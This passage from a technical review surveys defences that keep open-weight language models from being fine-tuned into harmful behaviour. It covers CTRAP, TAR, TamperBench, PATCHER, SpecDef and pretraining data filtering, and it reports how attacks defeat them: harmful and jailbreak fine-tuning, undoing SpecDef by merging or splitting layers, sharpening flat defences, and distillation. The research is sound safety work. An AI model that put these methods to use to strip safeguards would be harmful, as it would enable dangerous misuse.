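The first term is ordinary safety training. In the second term, θ − α∇L_h(θ) gives the weights the model would have after one harmful training step of size α. L_collapse is low when a model with those weights produces a fixed word, such as "error", whatever the conversation is about. The released model behaves normally, but a harmful training step should make it more likely to repeat that word.

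Yi and colleagues argue that removing selected harmful knowledge can't work for long, because a capable model quickly learns it again. They designed CTRAP for companies that sell fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with 500 harmful examples, Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, gave harmful responses 65.5% of the time with ordinary safety training and 11.3% with CTRAP. But the CTRAP figure was 2.5% with 300 examples and 7.2% with 400, so it was still rising when the test ended.

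### Fifteen defences, four formulas

In the 2026 survey *A Few Steps Further*, Itay Zloczower, Eyal Lenga and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences, most of them published since 2025, and grouped them by their intended effect on the attacker. Twelve, including TAR and RepNoise, use what the researchers call anchoring, which tries to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three, SEAM, SDD and CTRAP, rely on self-destruction.

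They also found that the fifteen training objectives reduce to four templates. In the formulas below, L_align combines the error on refusals with the error on ordinary tasks, L_c is the error on ordinary tasks, and L_h is the error in predicting harmful answers. The developer minimises the whole expression, and α, β and λ are weights.

| Template | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable region | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ) | Vaccine |
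| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = attack(θ) | TAR, CTRAP |
| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM |

The stable-region template looks for the most damaging small change within an allowed set and trains the model to keep refusing despite it. Vaccine applies these changes to the model's internal activity, while a later method, VAA, applies them to the weights. VAA first runs a trial attack to find which refusals the model forgets most easily, then trains more heavily on whichever group of examples the model is currently handling worse.

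When the goal is to remove information, the minus sign rewards a high error on harmful answers, and R_purge penalises any useful structure left in the model's internal response to harmful text. RepNoise's random noise serves this purpose.

Look-ahead methods simulate an attack and then apply a penalty, R, to the attacked weights, θ′. The penalty determines which strategy a method belongs to. TAR penalises the attacked model for recovering the blocked behaviour, and CTRAP penalises it for still being able to hold a conversation. Booster, an anchoring method, simulates one harmful step and penalises the resulting fall in error on harmful data.

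Coupling makes a model get worse at other things as it learns to give harmful answers, and it does this without simulating an attack. SEAM creates this link through the gradients, and SDD creates it through the training data.

Some defences do not fit neatly into one category. KT-IPA combines information removal with look-ahead, and Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote as a stable-region method in their tables but discuss it as look-ahead in their text. Still, the taxonomy makes a common weakness easy to see. The developer has to choose a size for Δ, a length for the simulated attack, or a point at which to oppose the gradients, and an attacker does not have to stay within those choices after release.

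### Seventy-two longer attacks

If that is the weakness, a defence that resists an attack at first should resist less as the same attack goes on. Zloczower and colleagues tested this without tailoring the attack to each defence. They applied six of the fifteen defences (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method based on stable regions) to four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers in three passes, using LoRA, an adapter method that needs less compute than full fine-tuning. With three learning rates, this made 72 runs, plus 12 on undefended models.

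At 21 points in each run, they measured the model's ability with 600 multiple-choice questions and its harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which uses a language model to score each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be for the harmful request. The reported harmfulness score is the average over 1,000 requests that the attack had not trained on. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the model refuses half the requests and answers the rest well, or that it gives mediocre answers to all of them.

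In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average, though the smallest rise was only 0.022, too little to matter much. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence against the defences. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished three passes through the data with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528, so the defences had made almost no difference. In most of the other runs, too, harmfulness rose during the first pass, at about the same stage as in the undefended model.

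The model also usually kept most of its ability after the attack. With Vaccine on Llama 2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, while the ability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537. CTRAP is meant to make the model stop working when attacked, but on Zephyr, an open chat model, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

VAA was the exception. With this defence, Zephyr's harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate, but the defence had already cut the model's ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, a loss few developers would accept. On Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. The attack made that model more harmful but left it too weak to be of much use to the attacker.

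The experiment also has gaps. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed, although the retests of TAR had shown that results can depend heavily on the seed. VAA might fail on Zephyr with another seed or after a fourth pass. They picked the best of several versions for four of the defences but used the last saved version of Booster and CTRAP. They also had to adapt the unlearning method, which was designed for hazardous biology. They did not attack SEAM, so the result applies to it only by analogy. But the attack was about as simple as an attack can be, and they mainly changed how long it lasted. They cite a rule of thumb from earlier research on adversarial attacks that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

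### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues varied the type of attack rather than its length in TamperBench. They ran nine kinds of attack on each of 21 open models with up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had already defended. Two attacks used ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, to imitate accidents. Six trained the model on harmful data in various ways, and the last left the weights unchanged and disturbed the model's internal activity while it was answering.

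An automated search ran 40 trials with different settings for every pair of model and attack, about 7,500 trials in all. For each pair, the researchers kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score. The limit is relative, so a model that starts at 45% has to finish at 40.5% or better.

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a harmful request comes with the kind of trick people use to get past a chatbot's refusals. Its average score was 0.84, only slightly higher than for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, which averaged 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA.

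TAR did best among the five ready-made defended models, lowering the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama. It also lowered the MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Part of that drop came from the model failing to answer in the requested format, but it also got more questions wrong.

Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences, using the inventors' default settings, and applied each to three models. Four of the defences, including Booster and SDD (the method with the unrelated answers), left both chat models' average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended versions'. Another two badly damaged the Llama models' abilities and still left them with average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70 after the harmful attacks.

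Default settings may not show a defence at its best, so they also tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a much weaker attack, a short one in which only one training example in fifty was harmful. Tuning Booster cut Qwen3's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but every version still reached at least 0.82 under the full attack. A company that sells fine-tuning could limit its customers to attacks about as weak as the short one, so Booster may be useful there, though not for published weights.

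A high StrongREJECT score does not mean that an answer is correct or would help anyone do harm. The figures also can't be compared with those from the 72 runs, where undefended Llama 3.1 finished at only 0.528, because the two groups used different requests and Hossain and colleagues kept the best of 40 attempts. Hossain and colleagues tested only whether models keep refusing, so their results provide little evidence about models that never learned the dangerous material.

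Model size is the other limit, since eight billion parameters is small for an open model. Hossain and colleagues ran a few preliminary attacks on larger models, with 30 trials each. Fine-tuning on harmful examples took a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to 0.86 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their eight-billion versions. The larger models were no harder to tamper with in these tests, but neither had any added defence, so some defences may work better or worse at that scale.

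### Simulating longer attacks

The best reply to these results is that the defences failed because their simulated attackers were too weak. Booster and CTRAP simulate only one step of an attack. TAR simulates 64, but it must run a new simulated attack for every update to the model.

PATCHER, a method from researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, reduces that cost. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), they fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and record the total change in its weights, δ. They then reuse this δ for the next 1,000 updates to the original, minimising

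α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

where L is the error in giving safe answers to harmful requests. The first term asks for safe answers from the attacked weights and the second from the released ones. After 1,000 updates they simulate a new attack, and they repeat the cycle 15 times. That takes 4,500 simulated attack steps. A fresh 300-step attack for every update would have taken 4.5 million.

They also derive a bound on how far the defender's updates point in the wrong direction when the real attack is longer than the simulated one:

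error ≤ η [M₋ T_real + M₊ G (T_real − T_sim)] + smaller terms

T_real and T_sim are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks, and η is the learning rate. M₋, M₊ and G describe how sharply the model's errors curve and how large the harmful gradient is compared with the safe one. Simulating more steps shrinks the second part of the bound, which is the argument for PATCHER. The first part grows with the length of the real attack whatever the defender does. The bound also assumes that the attacker uses the same data as the simulation.

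The main test of PATCHER used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and a 2,000-step attack that changed all of its weights by training it on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. On one set of harmful requests, the attacked model complied 18.2% of the time with PATCHER, against 56.0% with ordinary safety training and 57.4% with Booster. The PATCHER model learned the maths about as well as the others. As the theory predicts, protection depended heavily on the length of the simulation. Simulating 50 steps gave little protection, and most of the gain came between 50 and 300 steps.

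PATCHER defended less well against unfamiliar data. When the attacker used harmful examples from a second collection, the PATCHER model complied 37.1% of the time, still well below the 70.4% for a model with ordinary safety training. With examples from a third collection, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%, so PATCHER hardly helped. Its advantage also shrank as the attacker used more examples.

The comparison with TAR is hard to interpret. TAR's model complied 91.2% of the time after the main attack, far more often than a model with no special defence, so this version of TAR may not have been working as intended. PATCHER's main test was milder in one respect than the 72 runs, in which all 9,000 examples were harmful. The figures for PATCHER come from its developers, and neither *A Few Steps Further* nor TamperBench covers it.

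## SpecDef: slowing retraining, and the proof that the slowing can be undone

TAR, SEAM and PATCHER all train a model on harmful examples that the developer chose, and nobody can say in advance which other attacks these methods will resist. SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, needs no harmful examples. It changes a finished model's weights once, leaving the model's answers the same but making further training very slow or unstable. The workshop paper *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, described the method as a lock on training for any purpose. Rosati and colleagues then published the full version in February 2026, along with a proof that an attacker who understands the method can undo it.

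### Why steep curvature forces small steps

Each training step follows the slope of the model's error downhill, and curvature is how quickly that slope changes along the way. Where curvature is high, the slope changes soon after the step begins, so a long step overshoots the bottom and increases the error.

Two weights, u and v, are enough to show the effect. Suppose the error is

½(Lu² + v²)

The curvature is L in the u direction and 1 in the v direction. A step of size η changes the weights to

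u → (1 − ηL)u and v → (1 − η)v

If η is larger than 2/L, u grows with every step and training diverges. The best safe choice is η = 1/L, which takes u to zero at once but only shrinks v to 1 − 1/L of its value. When L is 10, v loses a tenth of its value per step and falls tenfold in about 22 steps. When L is 1,000, the same fall takes about 2,300 steps, because the steepness along u requires a small η, which slows learning along v even though v isn't steep.

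The delay comes from the mismatch between the two curvatures. If we measure the first weight in different units, as w = √L·u, the error becomes ½(w² + v²). Both curvatures are now 1, and a single step of size 1 reaches the minimum. If a defender creates a mismatch by changing units, an attacker can remove it by changing them again.

For a whole network, L stands for the highest curvature that training can meet. Rosati and colleagues use a standard result for the number of steps, k, that ordinary gradient descent needs to reach a point where the slope is at most ε:

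k ≥ (L · d / ε)²

Here d is the distance between the starting weights and the point where training settles. If the error is a simple bowl-shaped function of the weights, the number of steps for the best possible method that uses only the function's slope grows with the square root of L instead. Both formulas describe the worst case, so a particular attack may finish sooner.

A defender could also try to increase d or trap the attacker at a bad resting point. Rosati and colleagues reject the first idea because fine-tuning usually starts close to its goal, and the second because bad resting points are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The defender's remaining option is to target L.

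### Changing the weights without changing the answers

A network can compute the same function with many different sets of weights. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a = 2 and then by b = 3. With a = 200 and b = 0.03, it still multiplies the input by six, but the same small change in b moves the output 100 times as far. The curvature of the squared error along b is therefore 10,000 times as high.

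Real language models have the same freedom in their attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others. These layers use two tables of weights only through their product, so anyone can multiply one table by α and divide the other by α without changing any answer. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that plain gradient descent on the rescaled weights is equivalent to keeping the original weights, dividing the step size by α² for the enlarged table and multiplying it by α² for the other.

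### How SpecDef deforms a layer

SpecDef starts by breaking down a layer's weight matrix, θ, with a singular value decomposition:

θ = UΣVᵀ

U and V only rotate or reflect. All the stretching is in Σ, a list of numbers called singular values, each of which gives the amount of stretch in one direction. SpecDef multiplies the largest of them by α to make an inflated list, Σ̃, and rebuilds the layer as θ′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ. It then inserts a new layer straight after it:

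R = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ

The compensating layer shrinks the inflated directions by the same factor, so Rθ′ = θ. For example, suppose a layer stretches two directions by 5 and 2. If SpecDef inflates the first by 1,000, the new layer stretches them by 5,000 and 2. The compensating layer then multiplies them by 0.001 and 1, which restores the original 5 and 2.

This changes the model's curvature but not its outputs. Rosati and colleagues prove that the network's highest curvature is at least the inflated layer's largest singular value times a factor that depends on the other layers, the data and how well their main directions line up. Unless that factor is zero, a developer can make L as large as it likes by raising α. The factor can be very small for some layers, including the two attention tables described above, so SpecDef avoids those layers.

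In most of the language-model tests, Rosati and colleagues inflated 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Preparing ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, took less than 15 seconds. Even with α at one billion, scores on four tests of general ability changed by no more than one point, whereas TAR reduced general ability far more.

### Tests against earlier defences

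In their main test, which had also been used on TAR, Rosati and colleagues retrained Llama models on hazardous biology. Each run ended when the model passed 60% on the questions, when its error on ordinary text showed that it had collapsed, or after 510 steps. The researchers applied SpecDef to a model treated with ELM, a method of unlearning (further training meant to remove knowledge), and compared it with ten earlier defences. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs.

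| Defence | Lowest learning rate: steps (final accuracy) | 30 times higher: steps (final accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| ELM (unlearning) | 120 (0.607) | 20 (0.671) |
| RMU (unlearning) | 510 (0.558) | 23 (0.651) |
| GradDiff (unlearning) | 510 (0.444) | 50 (0.624) |
| RepNoise | 510 (0.468) | 33 (0.650) |
| ELM with SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 10 (0.195), collapsed | 10 (0.195), collapsed |

All ten earlier defences, including TAR, let the model pass 60% at one or more learning rates. With SpecDef, every run collapsed by the first check, at step ten. Rosati and colleagues count a collapse as a success for the defence, as the designers of self-destructing models do. SpecDef therefore works less by slowing retraining than the theory suggests. Training destroys the model at any step size large enough to be useful, and at much smaller step sizes the updates are too small to have any effect in the computer's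 arithmetic.

Protecting refusals took a much larger α. When Rosati and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on harmful questions and answers, the undefended model needed between 40 and 293 steps, depending on the learning rate, before more than 60% of its answers were harmful. With α at one million, every run collapsed within ten steps. With α at 10,000 and the lowest learning rate, at least one of the three runs passed the 60% mark without collapsing, within about 20 steps, compared with 293 for the undefended model. The smaller α made the attack faster because it enlarged the gradients without making training unstable. The same happened with gpt-oss-20b, where α = 1,000 failed and α = 10,000 worked.

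Image models gave a similar result. When Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef strongly enough to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the model produced no nudity even after an attempt to restore it. A weak application sometimes left more nudity than no defence. In related tests on artistic style, the retrained model produced only black images at the strongest settings, so some of SpecDef's best scores come from breaking the model rather than making it safe.

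Some training methods estimate the curvature and adjust their steps to it, which should help an attacker. Rosati and colleagues tried three: Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. Muon did best and could still train the model at α = 1,000, but every Muon run collapsed at α = 100,000. In a network small enough for the researchers to calculate the curvature in full, SpecDef had put most of the curvature in interactions between layers. Methods that estimate curvature separately for each weight or layer miss those interactions.

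These attackers were more varied than those in most papers proposing a defence, but none of them exploited the compensating layers that SpecDef adds. An attacker who knows about those layers can recover the original matrices by multiplying each layer by the inflated one before it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They did not try to hide the layers, because their limit theorem would also apply to a better-disguised version.

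### The limit theorem

The theorem supposes that the defender has raised the largest singular value in a network of n layers to M. An attacker can then bring it down to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)·n layers, without changing the model's outputs. The attacker splits each layer into k layers that share the stretching equally. If the defender has inflated a layer to 1,000,000, two layers can share that as 1,000 each, three as 100 each and six as 10 each. The size of the model grows in proportion to k, while the singular value that training has to cope with falls much faster. A defender who multiplies M by a thousand therefore adds only a few layers' worth of work for the attacker.

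A second theorem is meant to show that the defender has no better option. It assumes a network of weight matrices separated by fixed activation functions, the simple operations that let a network represent more than straight-line relationships. These functions must not enlarge differences between their inputs by much, their first two derivatives must stay similarly small, and the data must have a maximum size. Under these conditions, only changes to the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the outputs unchanged, and the attacker can reverse such changes by adding layers. Rosati and colleagues argue that modern language models fit these assumptions closely enough, and that only a very unusual design would not.

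The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the curvature has been manipulated and has the resources to train a larger model. When Rosati and colleagues inflated a single layer of Llama 3.1 a billionfold, adding three layers was enough for the model to relearn the biology in 30 steps. The attack needed more resources on a fully deformed model with 360 million parameters, because the effects of moderate stretching multiply across layers. The attacker had to make that model about four times larger for α = 100,000 and ten times larger for α = 10 million. The tenfold expansion raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

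A single ordinary graphics card can still handle that. A tenfold increase would be a serious expense for the largest open models, which already need a cluster of data-centre chips. But the attacker only faces this expense if there is no cheaper way around the defence, and SpecDef has one, which is to merge the compensating layers.

### Which defences the theorem covers

The abstract claims a limit on "a broad class" of methods that control the speed of training. Elsewhere the paper says that any method that slows harmful fine-tuning is open to the attack. The proofs cover only methods that leave a model's outputs almost unchanged at release and slow training by raising the model's highest curvature above any level the defender chooses. SpecDef is one of these methods, and any better-hidden version of it would be too.

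Rosati and colleagues found that TAR, RepNoise and the unlearning methods, unlike SpecDef, leave the singular values of the weights close to those of the undefended model. They therefore write in an appendix that the framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class". They suggest that these methods work in nearly the opposite way from SpecDef, by placing the model where the error on harmful data is locally flat, so that ordinary training steps make little progress.

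Flatness was easier to remove than steepness. Rosati and colleagues attacked the defended models with a very mild form of SpecDef to sharpen the flat directions. At a learning rate where RepNoise had held for 510 steps, the model now relearned the biology in 26. The RMU model relearned it in 23 steps and the GradDiff model in 196. With TAR, average accuracy reached only 51%, and at least one run collapsed. This is experimental evidence against particular defences, so a new method based on flatness might do better. Rosati and colleagues did not test SEAM or CTRAP, whose developers had not released defended models.

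Rosati and colleagues showed in October 2026 that removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that it will resist retraining either. They measured information by how much a model's weights or internal activity reveal about the harmful data or the answers to a harmful task. Rescaling the model leaves this quantity the same but can change the speed of retraining, so a guarantee based on information alone can't exceed the time needed to retrain the rescaled version that retrains fastest.

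That time can be very short. In one construction, the developer sets a final layer to give the same output for every input, so the output reveals nothing about the task. But the useful features remain in the layers underneath, and a single training step can reconnect them. The October paper also found that rescaling could erase the apparent advantage of models trained on filtered data, which the next section describes.

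### Accidents and attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish two situations in which someone might want a model to resist training. In what they call the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the defence, which is meant to prevent accidents and casual misuse. Such accidents include a model losing its refusals through harmless fine-tuning, or being trained with rewards that happen to encourage unsafe behaviour. In the security regime, motivated attackers with varying skill and money try to get around the defence.

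Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef only for the safety regime. In the security regime, they expect that a higher training cost would deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state that wants help with weapons.

Even in the safety regime, SpecDef has the serious drawback of blocking all training. If a company tried to train an open model as a school tutor, the model would keep its refusals only because the training failed. Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose tying the steep directions to particular kinds of data, so that harmful training fails and ordinary training works. Their October paper cites a follow-up on this idea, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, among work whose guarantees hold only under specified assumptions about the attack.

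*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) also aims to slow training on harmful data only. Earlier curvature-based attempts took too much computation for large models, because they had to estimate how the slope for each weight changes with every other weight. Nguyen and colleagues add plateaus, flat regions where harmful training has almost no slope to follow. They report that the defended models largely keep their general abilities and can still learn ordinary tasks, though with some trade-off. They say the method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Sharpening defeated the flat regions in earlier defences, so the plateaus would have to withstand it too.

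### Gates, keys and locked hardware

If controlling training speed can't provide security, other protections are needed, and Rosati and colleagues suggest four directions for research. One is changing the model's architecture. The other three come from computer security: hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running; functional encryption, which lets people compute a permitted result from encrypted data without seeing the data; and model compilation, which would presumably distribute the model as a finished program instead of editable weights. They have not built any of these.

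*Gradient Immunity* (2026) changes the model's architecture by adding a layer that acts as a gate. Harmful examples then produce no gradient, so the model learns nothing from them. In one test, the model could still separate harmful requests from safe ones after further training on harmless instructions, which SpecDef would not have allowed. But the protection lasts only as long as the gate catches every harmful example, since any that get through can start to retrain the model. The provider must also harden part of the model against changes, because someone with ordinary open weights could alter or remove the gate, so the release can be only partly open.

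Another option is to lock the model with a secret key. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) lock an image-recognition model so that it works only when the user inserts a secret trigger into each picture. They prove guarantees for the lock, which is designed to protect the owner's intellectual property. A developer who wanted everyone to be able to use the model would have to publish the trigger, which would defeat the lock.

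*Secret Coordinates*, a 2026 MIT student project by Choi, uses a key in a way that suits open models better. It rescales the weights according to a secret key, so that anyone can run the model but some kinds of editing are harder without the key. This is again function-preserving rescaling, meant to make the right change of units hard to find. Choi proves that editing is harder without the key, but only for one type of edit to a two-layer model with no activation functions, which is far simpler than a language model.

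In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tie a model to particular chips. Their soft locks make the model slower or less accurate on other hardware, and their hard locks use cryptography to link its operation to unique properties of an authorised chip. They find this feasible against an attacker who has the weights but no authorised chip. In an open release, the attacker is a member of the public, so authorising everyone's chips would include the attacker's. If the developer authorised only some chips, it would again be choosing who its customers are.

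Organisations could still run a model with locked or encrypted weights on their own premises, but researchers could not inspect it freely, and nobody could adapt it without permission. Releasing a model this way would be more like selling software without its source code than publishing open weights.

Even if the weights were perfectly locked, an attacker could train a second, unlocked model on the first model's answers, a process called distillation. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* proposes a defence that keeps the locked model useful but scrambles its ranking of possible next words, because that ranking helps the second model learn. Models distilled from a scrambled one did worse than models trained with label smoothing, a standard technique that doesn't involve learning from another model. An attacker could still train on the text of the answers, which has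 to stay good for the locked model to be useful.

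## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

TAR, SEAM and SpecDef start with a model that may already have learned the dangerous material. Developers who use data filtering remove that material from the training data, reasoning that nobody can extract from a model what it never learned. In direct comparisons, filtering has withstood more fine-tuning than defences added to a finished model, but researchers now disagree about how much of that durability comes from the missing knowledge.

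The retests of TAR suggested that it had hidden the model's knowledge of hazardous biology rather than removed it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that helped develop the filtering method described here, argues in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people use the model through interfaces the developer monitors. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data doesn't depend on monitoring, but it can't prevent someone from teaching the model that material later.

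### Building the filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without material relevant to biological threats. EleutherAI worked on the project with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with many more scientific papers and instructions. Training one model took 128 data-centre processors about five days, and the computing contract for all the pretraining was worth $476,000.

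The filter had two stages. For the first, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract specialised terms from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as relevant, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. This stage flagged any document that contained at least two of them. A simple text search like this takes very little compute, and more than 91% of the web pages passed without further checks. On test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless.

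The second stage was meant to recover those harmless documents. A classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, estimated the probability that each flagged document was relevant. The program removed documents that scored above a threshold, which O'Brien and colleagues set at only about 1% because they preferred losing harmless text to letting dangerous text through. Building and running both stages added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model.

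O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters in most of their tests. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the web pages and 9.36% of the final mixture. The weak filter treated the web pages the same way but used the classifier on the final mixture, where it removed 4.96%. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. When they used the classifier on the web pages with a threshold of 50%, it removed only 0.94% of them, which suggests that most of the 8.42% was harmless.

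### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that the TAR researchers had also used, but first they had to make it harder to score well on without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Three other language models all chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question, so O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions. They also made a second test that hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer by itself.

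| Before any attack (% correct) | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |

With the options hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. Filtering hardly changed general ability, whereas TAR had lowered it. The weakly filtered model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one, mostly because of one reading comprehension test, so the difference may not mean much.

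The filtered models still scored about ten points above chance when the prompt included the answer options. They may have learned some relevant biology from the remaining text, or some questions may still have been easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filter had lowered scores only by making the models less familiar with multiple-choice tests. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both improved by about two points, so unfamiliarity did not explain the gap between them.

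### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which an earlier study had found to be the most tamper-resistant method for finished models. Circuit breaking trains adapters at several layers to shift the model's internal activity on harmful text until it is at right angles to the original, while keeping its activity on harmless text the same. A second version also simulates an attacker who disturbs the model's internal activity during training. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it was expensive and delicate to train.

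The main attack in "Deep Ignorance" fine-tuned each model on biology papers from the WMDP project, including those the project's creators had used to write the test questions. It went through the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The researchers ran it four times, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA adapters. The longest comparable attack they found in earlier papers ran for 3,000 steps.

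The filtered models resisted this attack better than the circuit-breaking models, by more than a factor of ten according to O'Brien and colleagues. They show the scores under attack as curves and describe the models as resistant for "up to" 10,000 steps. That wording leaves it unclear how much of the lost performance the models had recovered by the end. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover it, and estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing time. If the models had not fully recovered by then, full recovery would cost more, but many attackers could afford several times as much.

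Fine-tuning on harmless text gave the best evidence that the knowledge was missing. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' biothreat scores stayed the same, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Unrelated text can apparently restore knowledge that a model was trained to suppress, but it can't teach biology the model never learned. Filtering should therefore also hold up when users fine-tune a model without meaning to weaken its safeguards.

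Filtering did worse against an attack that disturbs the model's internal activity without changing its weights. It raised the filtered models' scores surprisingly far when the answer options were visible, but not when they were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the models learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions from the attack. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant.

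In the version published at ICLR, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. They expect finding good training data to be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

That figure probably overstates what an attacker would have to spend, because it includes writing the test questions, which an attacker does not need. The papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. But WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and the material an attacker would want could be much harder to find and recognise. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how the effort of collecting such data relates to how well it works.

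### When the answer is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another AI model write a question about each that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but easy with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, as the unfiltered one did. An attacker could therefore make up for the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search tool or pasting in documents.

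Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, because the models then failed to use hazardous biology even when the prompt contained the answer. But circuit breaking is weak against fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking. Fine-tuning had undone the circuit breaking, so the models could use the abstracts, which contained the information that filtering had left out.

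O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little in these cases, since someone who can search for the information doesn't need a model to repeat it. This is convincing for the small models they tested, but a more capable model could explain documents that a novice couldn't follow, or combine facts from several of them. The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for customers it trusts.

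O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert would miss and one with drastic changes, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. The resulting models were no more resistant overall than those trained with filtering alone, and they often scored higher on the biothreat questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the rewritten papers helped the models guess because they sounded like biology, even though their facts were wrong.

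### Why filtering suits knowledge better than values

Filtering seems to work much less well when the developer wants to change how a model behaves. Pratyush Maini and others trained chat models with 1.7 billion parameters on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They and another group found that models trained on such data could be easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data.

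O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini's models, one filtered and one not. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with matching answers, then tested them on 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that began with examples of harmful answers. Circuit breaking protected these models better than filtering did.

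Deep Ignorance offers the speculative explanation that knowledge and propensities come from different parts of the training data. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that misses those documents has no other way to learn it. Complying with a harmful request, however, requires only a general habit of doing what people ask. A model may also need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it, as Maini and the other group had suggested. The evidence for this contrast is limited, because the tests of propensities used much smaller models than the biology tests, and different filters.

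If the explanation is right, filtering can't do much to protect a published model's values. Dishonesty and political bias aren't confined to a small set of documents, so a developer can't remove them as it removes virology papers. An attacker can also get training data easily, because almost anyone can write a few hundred examples of slanted or obedient answers, whereas teaching a model hazardous biology takes papers that someone has to select.

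### The October 2026 challenge

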